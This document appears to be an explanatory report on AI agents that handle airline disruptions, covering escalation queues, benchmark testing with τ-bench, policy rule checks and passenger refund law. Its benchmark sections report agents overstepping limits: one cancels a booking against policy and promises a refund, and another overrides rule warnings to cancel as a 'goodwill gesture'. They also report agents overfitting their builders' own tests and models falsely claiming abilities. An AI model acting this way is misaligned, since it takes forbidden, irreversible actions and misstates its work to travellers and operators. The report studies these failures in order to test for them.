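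Mukhi's evidence comes from ASAPP's customers. One of them cut repeat calls about the same issue by 90%. During a winter storm, customers rated AI-handled conversations more than 8 points higher than human-handled ones. The higher ratings don't show that the AI gave better service, because the cases that reached people were presumably harder and those customers had probably waited longer. Random assignment at Taobao avoided that problem for standard chats as a whole, and their ratings fell.

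### When everyone escalates at once

An agent that escalates correctly can still fail everyone if the people it calls on have no time. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for supervising AI agents, treats escalations as a queue and uses a standard formula from telephone engineering for the average wait:

average wait = (chance that a case has to wait) ÷ (cases staff can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

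The wait for a person rises steeply as arrivals approach the number staff can handle. Suppose an airline's agent has 300 chats an hour and passes 8% of them, or 24, to ten staff who need 20 minutes for each. The staff can handle 30 an hour, and with random arrivals the average wait is about 4 minutes. If the agent passes on 9%, the average wait is 13 minutes, and at 10% the queue keeps growing. A new model that escalates slightly more often than the old one could therefore overwhelm the staff even when the number of chats is normal.

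In a storm, the number of chats might triple while the share handed to a person stays at 8%. Then 72 cases an hour arrive at a desk that can finish 30. After four hours 168 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than five and a half hours, by which time the seats will be gone. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this with a fixed labour cost for each escalation, plus a delay cost that grows at least in proportion to the queue and can grow much faster.

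The usual staffing formula underestimates real queues because it assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studied a call centre for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where callers who hang up often redial later. The formula recommended up to 84% fewer staff than a model that includes redialling. A traveller's agent could make the problem much worse, since software can redial all night and hold a place in several queues at once. Providers should limit their agents to one place per traveller in any one company's queue.

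The airspace closures that began on 28 February 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran, tested the whole industry in this way. Cirium (2026), an aviation data company, counted 37% of scheduled departures from the Middle East as cancelled or not flown on the first day and about 65% on each of the next three. The share stayed above 20% until 20 March and didn't fall below 10% until the end of the month. Cirium roughly estimates that cancellations had affected 5 million passengers by 11 March.

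In a crisis, travel companies that had spent years promoting AI service turned to their staff, according to Skift's *Travel's AI Future Is in the Missing Middle* (2026). That article draws on Skift's *In a Crisis, Travel Companies Count on Humans*, which reported hours-long queues and rebookings delayed for days, and found that companies' crisis notices hardly mentioned AI and sent customers to people. The notices don't prove that companies had switched off their chatbots, but they do show where companies wanted customers to go.

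Some airlines' rules left little for software to do. Emirates (2026) told customers in April that they could not rebook a cancelled flight online and had to contact the airline, or their travel agent if they had used one. An AI agent that relied on the same web page could not have rebooked the flight either. Skift's *No Refunds, Long Waits, Canceled Rebookings* described "rolling waivers" at Etihad and Air India, which covered short travel periods and which the airlines extended from time to time. When such a waiver applies, the handover record should include its dates, because they may change before the clerk opens the case.

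Winter Storm Fern, which hit the United States in January 2026, was shorter and the published results are better, but they come from the vendor. ASAPP's *The summer travel season is going to be brutal* (2026) reported that the company's system handled more than 3,800 disrupted passengers of one airline over five days, resolved 40% of the cases without a person and kept satisfaction at 90%. One passenger with a 13-hour layover in Los Angeles had a new flight in eight minutes. By these figures, nearly 2,300 passengers still needed staff, and ASAPP doesn't report how long they waited.

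Mukhi also put the saving in labour at about $69,000 for an airline in an early-2026 storm. If that was the same airline, it saved roughly $45 for each passenger whose case no person touched. At the $36 an hour assumed for Ruth's support worker, that is well over an hour of a clerk's time, which seems high for a rebooking. Delta reported a 25-point gain in satisfaction during disruptions with its AI assistant on its June-quarter earnings call, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). An airline's own satisfaction score, like a vendor's, doesn't show whether the passengers who needed a person got one.

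### Triage, callbacks and reserve staff

Triage ranks people by how much each stands to lose instead of by who called first. It takes little effort to start and works within minutes. In March, Emirates let passengers change flights online only if their original travel date was within the next 72 hours, which kept later trips from competing with urgent ones. An agent can sort more finely because it has data on how many seats remain. Ruth could still get one of the two seats left on the morning flight, so she should go ahead of someone who travels in three weeks. She should also go ahead of someone whose alternatives have all sold out, since he loses little by waiting another hour. A stranded child or a passenger short of medication goes ahead of all of them.

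In the storm example, 72 cases an hour reach a desk that can finish 30. If the software could safely resolve 40% of them, as ASAPP's did with its cases, 43 would remain. If half of those concern flights more than three days away and can wait, the desk gets 22 an hour and can keep up. Staff can work through the postponed cases in the week after a two-day storm, but during five weeks of closures those cases become urgent while new ones are still arriving.

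Callbacks help, even though they add no capacity, because a passenger who trusts that someone will call has no reason to redial and can look for a hotel. They fail when the call comes while she is in the air, or when the seat sells out an hour before her turn. The agent can prevent both by including her disruption mandate in the record, so that the clerk can rebook her first and call afterwards.

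Only extra people, or software that handles some cases completely, can increase the number of cases the desk finishes. In the example, the airline would need at least 15 more people to keep up with 72 cases an hour, and they would need training, system access and authority to change tickets before the storm began. A company can draw them from sales desks and from staff who normally handle voluntary changes. Companies commonly use overtime instead. The Business Travel Magazine's *Middle East crisis* (2026) described corporate travel agencies working around the clock after the closures began, which nobody can do for five weeks. More staff would not have solved the problem for Southwest's passengers in 2022, because the airline couldn't tell which of its own flights would operate.

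AI can help existing staff handle more cases. Flight Centre, a travel agency group, told the trade site Karryon that during the March closures its agents used AI tools to search for seats across airlines and manage the surge in enquiries, while they worked on the complicated rebookings themselves. This shortens each case but doesn't reduce the number of cases. If it cut handling time from 20 minutes to 12, the same ten people could finish 50 cases an hour instead of 30. They would still fall short of 72, but with the postponed trips out of the way they could keep up without extra clerks.

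## Testing bookings, refusals and escalations before release

A travel company can test its agent on simulated travellers and made-up bookings before release. Alibaba learned how its takeovers went by watching real customers, but most of them lost little by waiting. A travel company shouldn't learn that way, because a mistake on a night like Ruth's may be impossible to put right by morning. A public benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) already uses simulated customers and bookings to test agents on airline customer service. It tests bookings well, refusals fairly well and escalations hardly at all.

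### A simulated customer and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent being tested gets a written policy and tools, which are functions it can call to search for flights, to look up, book, change or cancel reservations, and to transfer the customer to a human.

Another language model plays the customer. Its hidden instructions describe who the customer is, what she wants and what she will accept, and the agent must ask questions to find this out. In one task, she wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse, then suggest cancelling and rebooking.

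The researchers wrote each of the 50 airline tasks so that only one final state of the database is correct. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that state and checks that the agent's messages contained any required facts, such as a refund amount. The agent must pass both checks to get any credit. This method is easy to run and leaves little room for opinion, but it doesn't cover how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass by making the right change without asking the customer to confirm it.

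The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, they reject a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many free bags each class of customer gets, exist only in the policy text, so a careless agent can break them.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised the airline tasks and added phone-support tasks in which the customer has tools too. For example, the agent can't switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk her through it. GPT-4.1's success rate on these tasks was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled everything itself. Unfortunately, the airline tasks have no equivalent, even though an assistant helping Ruth with a United booking also has to guide her while she presses the buttons.

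### What the transfer rule leaves out

Under the benchmark's airline policy, the agent should transfer a customer to a human only if the request is outside what the agent can do. That rule makes sense for a simple help desk, but it omits most reasons to escalate during a disruption.

The test's transfer rule ignores distress, so a frightened traveller stays with the agent as long as its tools can rebook her. The rule also ignores uncertainty. An agent that is 60% sure it has chosen the right flight has no reason to get help if booking flights is within its scope. Transfers at the simulated airline are instant, so nobody waits in a queue. Only the agent's own actions change the database, so no other passenger can take the last seat while the agent is deciding what to do.

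The scoring makes this worse because a transfer doesn't alter the database, so the checker can't distinguish a good transfer from a bad one. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI models, notes on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard that an agent would pass a typical refusal task by transferring the customer immediately. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a version of the benchmark in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to prevent a forbidden change. With a checker that looks only at the database and required phrases, an agent that sent every customer straight to a human could pass nearly half of these tasks, even though it would overwhelm staff during a storm.

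### Succeeding on every attempt

OpenRouter describes a run in which GPT-4o mini cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel and promised a $208 refund. In another run, the same model refused the same request. To measure this kind of inconsistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* separate attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the agent makes *n* attempts at each task and succeeds on *c* of them, the estimate is:

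pass^k = average over tasks of [ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes ÷ ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts]

If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or 0.5.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a 0.9⁸ chance of succeeding eight times in a row, or about 43%, if the attempts are independent. But an agent can average 90% in other ways:

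| Agent's chance of success per attempt | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

An agent that averages 90% therefore has a pass^8 of at least 43%, and real agents do better than this simple calculation implies. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the benchmark's online-shopping tasks in 2024. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was just under 25%, because some tasks were easy for GPT-4o and others were nearly impossible.

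The last agent in the table is the easiest to manage because the company can identify the tenth task and send those cases to staff. Random failures are harder to plan for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so every time. Accuracy had improved much more than consistency. Ruth needs the agent to succeed only once, so her chance is the single-attempt success rate. The company can leave to the agent the kinds of request for which pass^k is high.

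### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024, the best model on the airline tasks, GPT-4o, succeeded on 35% of attempts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 reached 56% on the τ² version, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 56% on the original tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline*. By 20 November 2026, the top score on OpenRouter's leaderboard was 80%.

GPT-5.1, a year-old model, got that score, and the next eleven entries were within about two points of it. Repeated runs of a single model typically varied by one to three points, and one task in 50 is worth two points. The leaderboard still separates strong models from weak ones, which scored as low as 12%, but it doesn't help in choosing among the leaders.

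Nor does 80% mean that the best agents mishandle one customer in five. Some of the remaining failures come from the test itself:

- Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They used only the other 26, on which models did significantly better. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* still shows results for all 50, from 21% to 59%, with a warning about the faulty tasks.
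- Simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people check 100 airline conversations and found customer errors in 47. In 13 of them, the error made the task impossible, so at that rate even a perfect agent would fail about one attempt in eight.
- The check for required facts is literal. In one task the agent has to report a saving of $23,553, and OpenRouter points out that an agent that wrote "$23,552.50" would fail.

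τ² scores from different tests are not comparable either. In August 2026, Kang and colleagues measured 64% for GPT-5.4, well below the older GPT-5.1's score on OpenRouter. They used a different model to play the customer and scored whether the agent had behaved as the task required. Anyone quoting a τ² score should say who ran the test and which model played the customer.

The average also doesn't show how much better GPT 5.4 was at refusing than at acting. In the same study, it passed 87% of attempts at refusal tasks but only 43% of attempts at tasks where it had to change something. It succeeded on all four attempts at 75% of the refusal tasks and 19% of the others. The 19% figure matters most to a company choosing an agent to rebook stranded passengers.

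### Rule checks in front of the booking tools

Code can enforce a company's policy the same way it enforces a traveller's mandate. In September 2026, Zhang, Kweon and Han tested this on the τ² airline tasks in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They had a language model turn the written policy into 16 rules. Code then checked every attempt to change a booking against the rules and the current database. If an action broke a rule, the code blocked it and sent the agent the reason. The agent was Qwen3-235B, an open model, which attempted each of the 50 tasks twice.

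| | No rule checks | Rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Success on both attempts | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Attempts with a wrongful action | 0.54 | 0.35 |

A wrongful action here is any change to the database that isn't part of the correct solution. The gain of 0.15 on one attempt is probably real, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.26. The code blocked 33 actions, including 14 cancellations that the policy didn't allow, and let no rule-breaking action through.

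Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that warned the agent but let the action go through if the agent repeated it. The agent overrode the warning eight times. In one conversation, it cancelled as a "goodwill gesture" after the simulated customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. Overall success was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for blocking, a difference that could be due to chance. But no override is acceptable when a cancellation can't be reversed.

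The checks barely helped a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose score rose from 0.73 to 0.755, a difference that could be due to chance. It rarely tried anything forbidden. Its mistakes were choosing the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in otherwise permitted actions, which an eligibility rule can't detect. For a traveller's agent, checking orders against the mandate would catch some of these mistakes, such as booking a flight that lands after Ruth's deadline.

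Rules can also block correct actions. When the researchers had a model write a new set of rules from the same policy, using an earlier and less refined vocabulary, those rules would have blocked 10 of 49 correct actions. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem with ToolGuard, another team's set of code checks. On a single attempt, ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's success on refusal tasks from 87% to 97%, but cut its success on tasks that required a change from 43% to 21%.

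Their own system, PolicyGuide, raised success to 98% on refusals and 59% on changes. It turns the policy into a flowchart, and another model tracks where each request stands and gives the agent its next step.

A developer should therefore replay past bookings that staff handled correctly and count how many the rules would have blocked. The checks in Zhang's experiment could not pass a case to a person, so they would have refused a traveller with a valid exception. In a real product, a blocked action that the traveller disputes should go to someone with the authority to allow it.

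### A release test for disruptions

No public benchmark fills these gaps for cancelled flights, so a travel company has to write its own test. A good way to start is with groups of cases that differ by a single fact. In each of these, the airline has cancelled Ruth's night flight from Boston and is offering a free seat in the morning:

| What differs | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The seat fits her disruption mandate | Take it |
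| The flight lands after the wedding | Ask Ruth |
| She uses a powered wheelchair | Pass the case to staff |
| The booking shows the new flight but the ticket doesn't | Pass the case to staff |
| She writes "can someone just call me" | Pass the case to staff |

An agent that transfers everyone fails the top row, and one that always takes the seat fails the rest. Two experienced clerks should label the cases separately, and the company should drop or rewrite any on which they disagree. The test then needs four main measures:

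| Measure | What to count | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| False escalations | Cases sent to staff, out of those the agent should have handled | Few enough for the desk to keep up |
| Missed escalations | Cases the agent kept, out of those that needed staff | None for children, medical needs and requests for a person |
| Irreversible errors | Unwanted cancellations, lost seats and non-refundable purchases at any point | None in 300 different cases |
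| Time to a person | Minutes from the event that called for a person until someone with power over the ticket accepts | Before the last suitable seat sells, in nine cases out of ten |

The pass marks are a judgement, and a company should set its own from the cost of each error.

A low rate of false escalations can still overwhelm the staff, because most cases don't need a person. Suppose 80 of 1,000 cases do. The agent correctly passes on 72 of those and wrongly passes on 5% of the other 920, which is 46. Staff receive 118 cases, nearly 40% of them unnecessary. At 300 chats an hour, that is 35 cases an hour, but the ten clerks in the earlier example can finish only 30. To get down to 27 an hour, the agent would have to keep its false escalation rate below 2%. The eight missed cases might include a stranded child, so the average miss rate alone is not enough to justify a release.

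Testers need to check every action for irreversible errors, because the final database can look right after a serious mistake. An agent might cancel Ruth's seat by accident and buy it back a minute later. This works in a test, but on a full flight she could lose the seat. If the agent makes no irreversible errors in 300 different cases, that suggests a true error rate below 1%. Running 30 cases ten times each shows how consistent the agent is, but covers only 30 situations.

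Somebody should also read a sample of the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card. They also threw out the results of one ready-made agent because it contained leaked answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks for every model.

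### Simulating the storm

For the storm cases, the imitation airline has to keep changing while the agent works. Seats should sell out minute by minute. The airline's software should rebook some passengers at the same moment the agent does, then cancel a few of the replacement flights two hours later. One page should quote $310 for a change that ought to be free. The staff desk needs a fixed number of simulated clerks who take 20 minutes per case, so that each unnecessary escalation delays somebody else. The company can then triple the number of travellers and see whether urgent cases still reach a clerk in time.

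The test should include technical faults, though these may not be the main weakness. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most models coped. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. Stranded passengers often type in fragments, so each case should come in several wordings, including badly written ones.

The simulated travellers need testing too. Barres and colleagues found that simulated customers made errors in 47% of conversations in the airline tasks but only 16% in the phone-support tasks, a drop they attribute to giving the customer a mock phone to use. A simulated Ruth would probably behave more reliably with a mock airline app and boarding pass than with a page of instructions. Simulated clerks can show how the queue grows, but the company needs a timed drill with real clerks to find out whether they can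 act on the handover record.

The people who built the agent shouldn't write the whole test. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), AI models built agents and wrote their own tests to improve them. In 65% of the builds, the agent soon got a nearly perfect score on its builder's test, which typically had only seven or eight examples. For airline agents built by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 37 points on the builder's test but only 6 points on tasks the builder had never seen. Human developers may write better tests, but they too tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Someone outside the team should write some of the cases and keep them secret until the release decision.

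Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a pilot. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the rules. It should also retest after changing the firm that hosts the model, because OpenRouter finds that the same model can score differently from one host to another.

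### Trials on real websites

Bain's booking trials are a useful complement to τ-bench because they used real websites, which don't respond in a fixed format as imitation tools do. Bain tried to book with several European and North American airlines and two big online agencies, using three methods: the agencies' own plug-ins for AI assistants, agents that operate a browser, and links that a language model generated. A trial counted as a success if it reached the payment page, even without a purchase, but none of the three methods got that far reliably.

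Besides date pickers, browser agents got stuck on CAPTCHAs, login codes, identity checks, seat and bag selection, and expired sessions, and a person often had to step in. Some agents gave up and sent the user to an agency or a price-comparison site. In Bain's report on the trials, *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings?*, Khomenko and Weston (2026) add that the language models often claimed they could create links with the traveller's details already filled in, but at best produced ordinary search links.

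A company's own trial should use the sellers that its customers use and continue past the payment page, since a charge on the card doesn't prove that the airline has issued a ticket. If the seller permits agents, an employee can have the agent buy a refundable ticket in the employee's name, check that the booking has a ticket number, then change and cancel the booking. The trial should record how often a person had to step in, because a traveller who expected the agent to finish the job may not be looking at her phone.

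## What travellers are owed when a flight is cancelled, delayed or changed

When the airline cancels Ruth's night flight from Boston, she has the same rights whether she, a travel clerk or an AI assistant made the booking. Those rights depend on where the trip starts, which airline operates the flight and which company charged her card. She can lose some of these rights if her assistant accepts an offer too soon.

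US law entitles Ruth to her money back if she decides not to travel. European law also entitles her to another flight, meals and a hotel, and often to a fixed cash payment. According to the Council of the EU's *Air passenger rights*, the European rules cover flights from EU airports on any airline, and flights into the EU on an EU airline. So they protect her on the way home from Lisbon, but on the way out from Boston only if an EU airline operates the flight.

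### Refunds in the United States

The Department of Transportation adopted the refund rules in 2024 as Part 260 of the federal aviation regulations. If an airline cancels a flight or changes it significantly, a passenger who chooses not to travel gets back the fare, taxes and fees for extras, even on a non-refundable ticket. A delay counts as significant at three hours or more on a domestic flight and six or more on an international one, according to a compliance guide from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024). A change of airport or a move to a lower cabin also counts.

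The delay thresholds matter only for flights that still operate. In a 2025 case, United replaced Tzvi Silver's nonstop flight from Tel Aviv to Newark with a route through Munich that delayed him by 5 hours and 20 minutes. He refused it and got a refund. He later complained to the U.S. Department of Transportation about United's conduct in an Israeli lawsuit over the same flight. The department's *Order of Dismissal* (2026), which dismissed that complaint, noted that he could reject the new flight "for any reason or no reason".

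The merchant of record pays the refund. If that is the airline, it must pay automatically, within seven business days for a credit card and 20 calendar days for other forms of payment. If an online agency charged the card, it must pay only once the passenger asks. For credit cards, the agency's seven business days start when the airline sends it the information about the refund, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Ruth's airline charged the $840 fare, so she shouldn't need to ask. If the agency had charged her, the assistant would need to ask the agency for the refund and check that the airline had responded.

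Silver's second complaint shows the difference. He had bought that ticket through Expedia, and United pointed out that it was not the merchant of record. Expedia refunded him, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's other *Order of Dismissal* (2026). Travel agents dislike this arrangement because an agency may have to refund money it has already passed to the airline. *DOT Imposes Unsustainable Refund Obligations on Travel Advisors*, in Travel Market Report, sets out their case.

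The refund covers only the flights Ruth hasn't used. By six in the evening she has already flown from Denver to Boston, so the airline can keep the value of that flight. If she took the refund, she would be in Boston with part of her money and no flight home, so it is a poor choice unless she can find another flight at a good price.

Part 260 is still in force, but the department now enforces it less strictly. Under the rule, a flight that gets a new number counts as cancelled, even if nothing else changes. In December 2025 the department stopped enforcing refunds in such cases, and it has since extended the pause to 7 July 2027, according to Eckert Seamans' *Enforcement Discretion Extended as Applied to Specific Refund Regulations*. It is also working on a new definition of a cancelled flight. An assistant that watches for changes should therefore compare times, airports and cabins before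 telling Ruth she can have her money back. TravelPulse Canada's *U.S Department of Transportation Watchdog Wants to Soften Fines, Enforcement Against Airlines* described a proposal to ease the penalties for airlines that break consumer rules.

### Meals, bumping, second thoughts and a live person

No federal rule makes a US airline pay a fixed sum for a delay or provide a hotel. In 2025 the department dropped an earlier plan to require cash compensation, so what Ruth gets that night depends on the airline's own promises. American Airlines' *Customer service plan* (2025) offers a hotel room, transport and meal vouchers only on request when the airline caused the problem, but passengers pay for their own hotel and meals when the cause is weather. Her assistant should ask the airline for the reason, and then for the vouchers.

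The department can hold airlines to such promises. But in December 2025 it announced that it would use its discretion in enforcing them when the disruption is caused by unscheduled maintenance that safety regulators have ordered.

Ruth's trip is international, so she may also have a claim under a treaty called the Montreal Convention. It makes the airline liable for losses caused by delay, unless the airline took all reasonable measures to avoid them or could not have taken any. The cost of her non-refundable room in Lisbon is the kind of loss she could claim. The limit is 6,303 special drawing rights (an international currency unit), or more than $8,000. She has two years to sue.

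Airlines have to pay passengers they bump from an oversold flight against their will, under Part 250 of the same regulations. On domestic flights, the airline owes 200% of the one-way fare, up to $1,075, if the replacement arrives one to two hours late, and 400%, up to $2,150, if it arrives later than that. On international flights from the US, the higher rate starts at four hours. The airline owes nothing if it gets the passenger there within an hour of the original time. It normally has to pay the same day.

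Under the 24-hour cancellation rule, an airline can offer a free 24-hour hold on the fare instead of free cancellation, according to the eCFR, and the rule doesn't cover travel agencies. Ruth's assistant booked through an online agency, so her right to cancel for free would depend on the agency's policy. Before buying, the assistant should check that policy and tell her exactly when free cancellation ends.

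The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires airlines to give customers free access to live agents around the clock, through channels such as phone, chat or text. A chatbot can answer first, but customers must be able to get past it to a person. The Act sets no time limit for reaching an agent, so a passenger who spends five hours waiting during a storm may have no complaint under it. It covers only airlines, so the provider of Ruth's assistant has no such duty.

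### Europe before and after October 2027

The European rules are in Regulation 261/2004, usually called EU261. When an airline cancels a flight, it has to let the passenger choose between a refund within seven days, a replacement flight at the earliest opportunity, and a replacement flight on a later date that suits her. While she waits, the airline owes her meals and, if she has to stay overnight, a hotel. It owes these even when a storm caused the cancellation.

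The airline also owes Ruth compensation if she arrives more than three hours late, or if it cancels less than 14 days before departure without offering a close alternative. The amount is €250 for trips up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer trips within the EU and other trips up to 3,500 km, and €600 for all other trips. The airline would owe her €600 for a cancelled flight home from Lisbon to Denver. It does not have to pay if it can prove that extraordinary circumstances, such as severe weather or closed airspace, caused the problem and that no reasonable measure would have avoided it.

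The UK kept its own version of EU261 after leaving the EU, with payments of £220, £350 and £520. The EU's recent changes don't apply to the UK version, so the two sets of rules will soon differ.

EU lawmakers have been working on two revisions. The first, which amends EU261 itself, is law. The European Parliament approved it by 646 votes to 12 on 7 July 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026). It came into force on 22 October as Regulation 2026/2202, and most of it applies from 23 October 2027, according to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), published by a company that pursues passengers' claims. Until then the old rules apply. The compensation amounts and the three-hour threshold stay the same, but several changes matter to anyone building a travel agent. They appear in the text adopted as the European Parliament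 and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026):

- **Buying your own replacement.** If the airline hasn't offered a comparable flight within three hours, the passenger can arrange one and claim up to 400% of the original ticket price and booking fees.
- **Return flights.** An airline can no longer refuse to carry a passenger home because she didn't take the outbound trip on the same ticket. Under the new rule the airline would have to let Ruth board in Lisbon even if her assistant's separate ticket had made her a no-show on the way out.
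- **Names.** Airlines must correct a misspelled name free of charge at least once, if the request arrives at least 48 hours before departure. The company that made the booking can send the request.
- **Hotels.** In extraordinary circumstances the airline can stop paying after three nights, except for passengers with specific needs, such as disabled people and unaccompanied children. That limit would have mattered during the five weeks of airspace closures in March 2026.

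The first of these changes has conditions that an assistant that rebooks immediately could easily miss. Suppose that in 2028 the airline cancels Ruth's 11 a.m. flight from Lisbon the evening before. She has to tell the airline that she still wants to travel, and for a cancelled flight the three hours start at the scheduled departure. Once she has told the airline, she can buy her own seat from 2 p.m. and claim up to $3,420 on an $855 booking. If her assistant buys a seat at 9 p.m. the night before, she can't claim the money under this rule.

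The second revision covers enforcement, and refunds paid through an agency. Parliament approved it on 20 October 2026 by 652 votes to 2. The airline would have seven days to send the money to the agency, and the agency another seven to pass it on, according to The Brussels Times' *Airlines face tougher refund rules as EU Parliament backs sweeping travel reforms* (2026). The refund would include the agency's fee.

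EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Standard Travel Claims and Flight Refund Deadlines* (2026) reported that on 21 October the measure still needed formal approval from the Council, which represents the member states. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU stärkt Rechte von Reisenden* (2026), published on 19 November, presented the fee refund as a coming change and mentioned others due in October 2027. This may mean the Council has since approved the measure, but the first revision also takes effect that month, so the article isn't proof. A developer should treat the 14-day limit as likely but not yet binding.

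### When an agency or a tour company took the money

Under EU261 the airline owes the refund, even if the passenger paid an agency. But the money often goes back through the agency, and passengers can wait while the airline and the agency refer them to each other. The second revision is meant to end this by giving each company its own deadline.

Whether the refund includes the agency's fee is a separate dispute. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that it includes an agency's commission unless the agency set it without the airline's knowledge. From October 2027, EU261 will list booking fees as part of the refund. *ECTAA Raises Concerns over passenger rights agreement* (Corry, 2026) reports that ECTAA, which represents European travel agents, has raised concerns about the refund provisions in the second revision. Agents can fairly argue that they did their work when they sold the ticket,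 but a passenger who pays a $15 fee for a flight that never leaves has received nothing useful. US rules can let an agency keep a fee that it clearly disclosed as non-refundable, so Ruth may lose the fee on her outbound flight.

The company that provides the assistant may have duties of its own in Europe. The new law also amends the regulation on airlines' liability for passengers and baggage, where it defines an intermediary as a business that acts "on behalf of an air carrier or a passenger" to conclude a transport contract. That seems to describe a company whose software books flights for travellers. This text of EU261 uses the same word without defining it, and a court would probably give it a similar meaning. If so, the provider would have to tell travellers before purchase whether their flights are on separate contracts, explain their rights and set up a complaints process. Companies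 planning to launch in Europe should assume that these duties apply to them.

Package holidays have stronger protection. Under the EU's package travel directive, a company that combines at least two kinds of travel service for one trip, such as a flight and a hotel, can become the organiser. The organiser is then responsible for the whole trip, including services that other companies provide. It must fix what goes wrong or lower the price, and help travellers in difficulty. If a serious change entitles a traveller to cancel, the organiser must refund her within 14 days. The UK has similar rules. The traveller gets her refund from the organiser but can still claim compensation from the airline under EU261, though she can't collect twice for the same loss.

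An AI agent could create a package by accident. The directive covers services that a traveller selects at a single point of sale before agreeing to pay, even if she ends up with separate contracts. If a European customer chooses a flight and a room in one chat and approves both with one tap, the chat may count as that point of sale. The agent's provider could then owe her a refund for the whole holiday if the airline cancels, though it might argue that it only passed her orders to the sellers. Asking her to approve the flight and the hotel separately reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the directive also covers some linked bookings made within 24 hours.

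### How accepting a new flight can end the right to a refund

Ruth can choose between a new flight and a refund. In the US, she loses her right to a refund if she accepts the new flight or travels on it. Under the revised EU261, she can ask for a refund or a flight on a later date until she accepts the airline's earliest replacement flight or decides to arrange her own.

That makes a quick acceptance risky. Suppose the unused part of Ruth's ticket is worth $650, and another airline is selling a round trip from Boston to Lisbon, leaving tonight, for $550. If she takes the refund and buys that ticket, she arrives on time and has $100 left over. If her assistant has already accepted the free morning flight, she no longer has that choice, and the original airline can treat a request for money as an ordinary cancellation.

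Ruth doesn't accept a new flight just because it appears in her booking. Silver said that United had rebooked him unilaterally, and the department treated the rebooking as an offer he was free to reject. Part 260 has a similar safeguard for vouchers, in a section on the passenger's "affirmative acceptance" of alternative compensation. So when the airline moves Ruth at 6:05 p.m. to a flight the next morning, her assistant can leave the seat in the booking and tell her about it, without accepting or declining it. She can still choose either while she thinks, unless the airline sets a deadline. If she has to confirm to keep the seat, the assistant needs to know what she would want.

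None of these rules mentions acceptance by software. In the US, a federal law on electronic signatures allows software to form a contract for someone if its action is legally attributable to that person. The airline sees a click from Ruth's account and will assume she made it. If her disruption mandate covered the flight, she is probably bound. If the assistant went beyond the mandate, she may have a claim against its provider, but the airline has little reason to reopen the choice.

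In Europe, the nearest guidance comes from a 2024 case about a voucher from the Portuguese airline TAP. The Court of Justice held that a passenger could agree to a voucher by completing an online form, provided the airline had first given her clear information so that she could make an informed choice. From October 2027, EU261 will require a passenger's "explicit agreement on a durable medium", such as an email she can keep, before the airline reroutes her. It will also ban airlines from preselecting an option.

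There is a reasonable case for letting Ruth's assistant give that agreement. She chose the assistant and set its limits, and the regulation already allows a third party with a valid mandate to claim compensation for a passenger. But the rule is there so that a person can weigh the refund against the replacement flight, and Ruth can't weigh a flight she doesn't yet know about. An instruction to "handle any disruption" seems too vague to count as explicit agreement. A mandate that describes the acceptable flights and says that she gives up her refund by taking one would be much more likely to count.

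An airline's own software is in a weaker position to choose for Ruth. If the airline's chatbot picked her replacement flight and recorded her agreement, it would be doing what the ban on default settings is meant to prevent. The airline can still reserve a seat for her automatically, but it needs her answer before treating the matter as settled.

Ruth's disruption mandate therefore needs another line, such as "Accept a free flight that meets these limits, even though I lose my refund." Without it, the assistant should hold the seat and ask her. It should never accept a voucher on its own, since vouchers, unlike seats, don't sell out. At United, where the contract bars AI agents from servicing tickets, Ruth should respond to the offer herself.

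### Has software denied her boarding if it gives her seat away?

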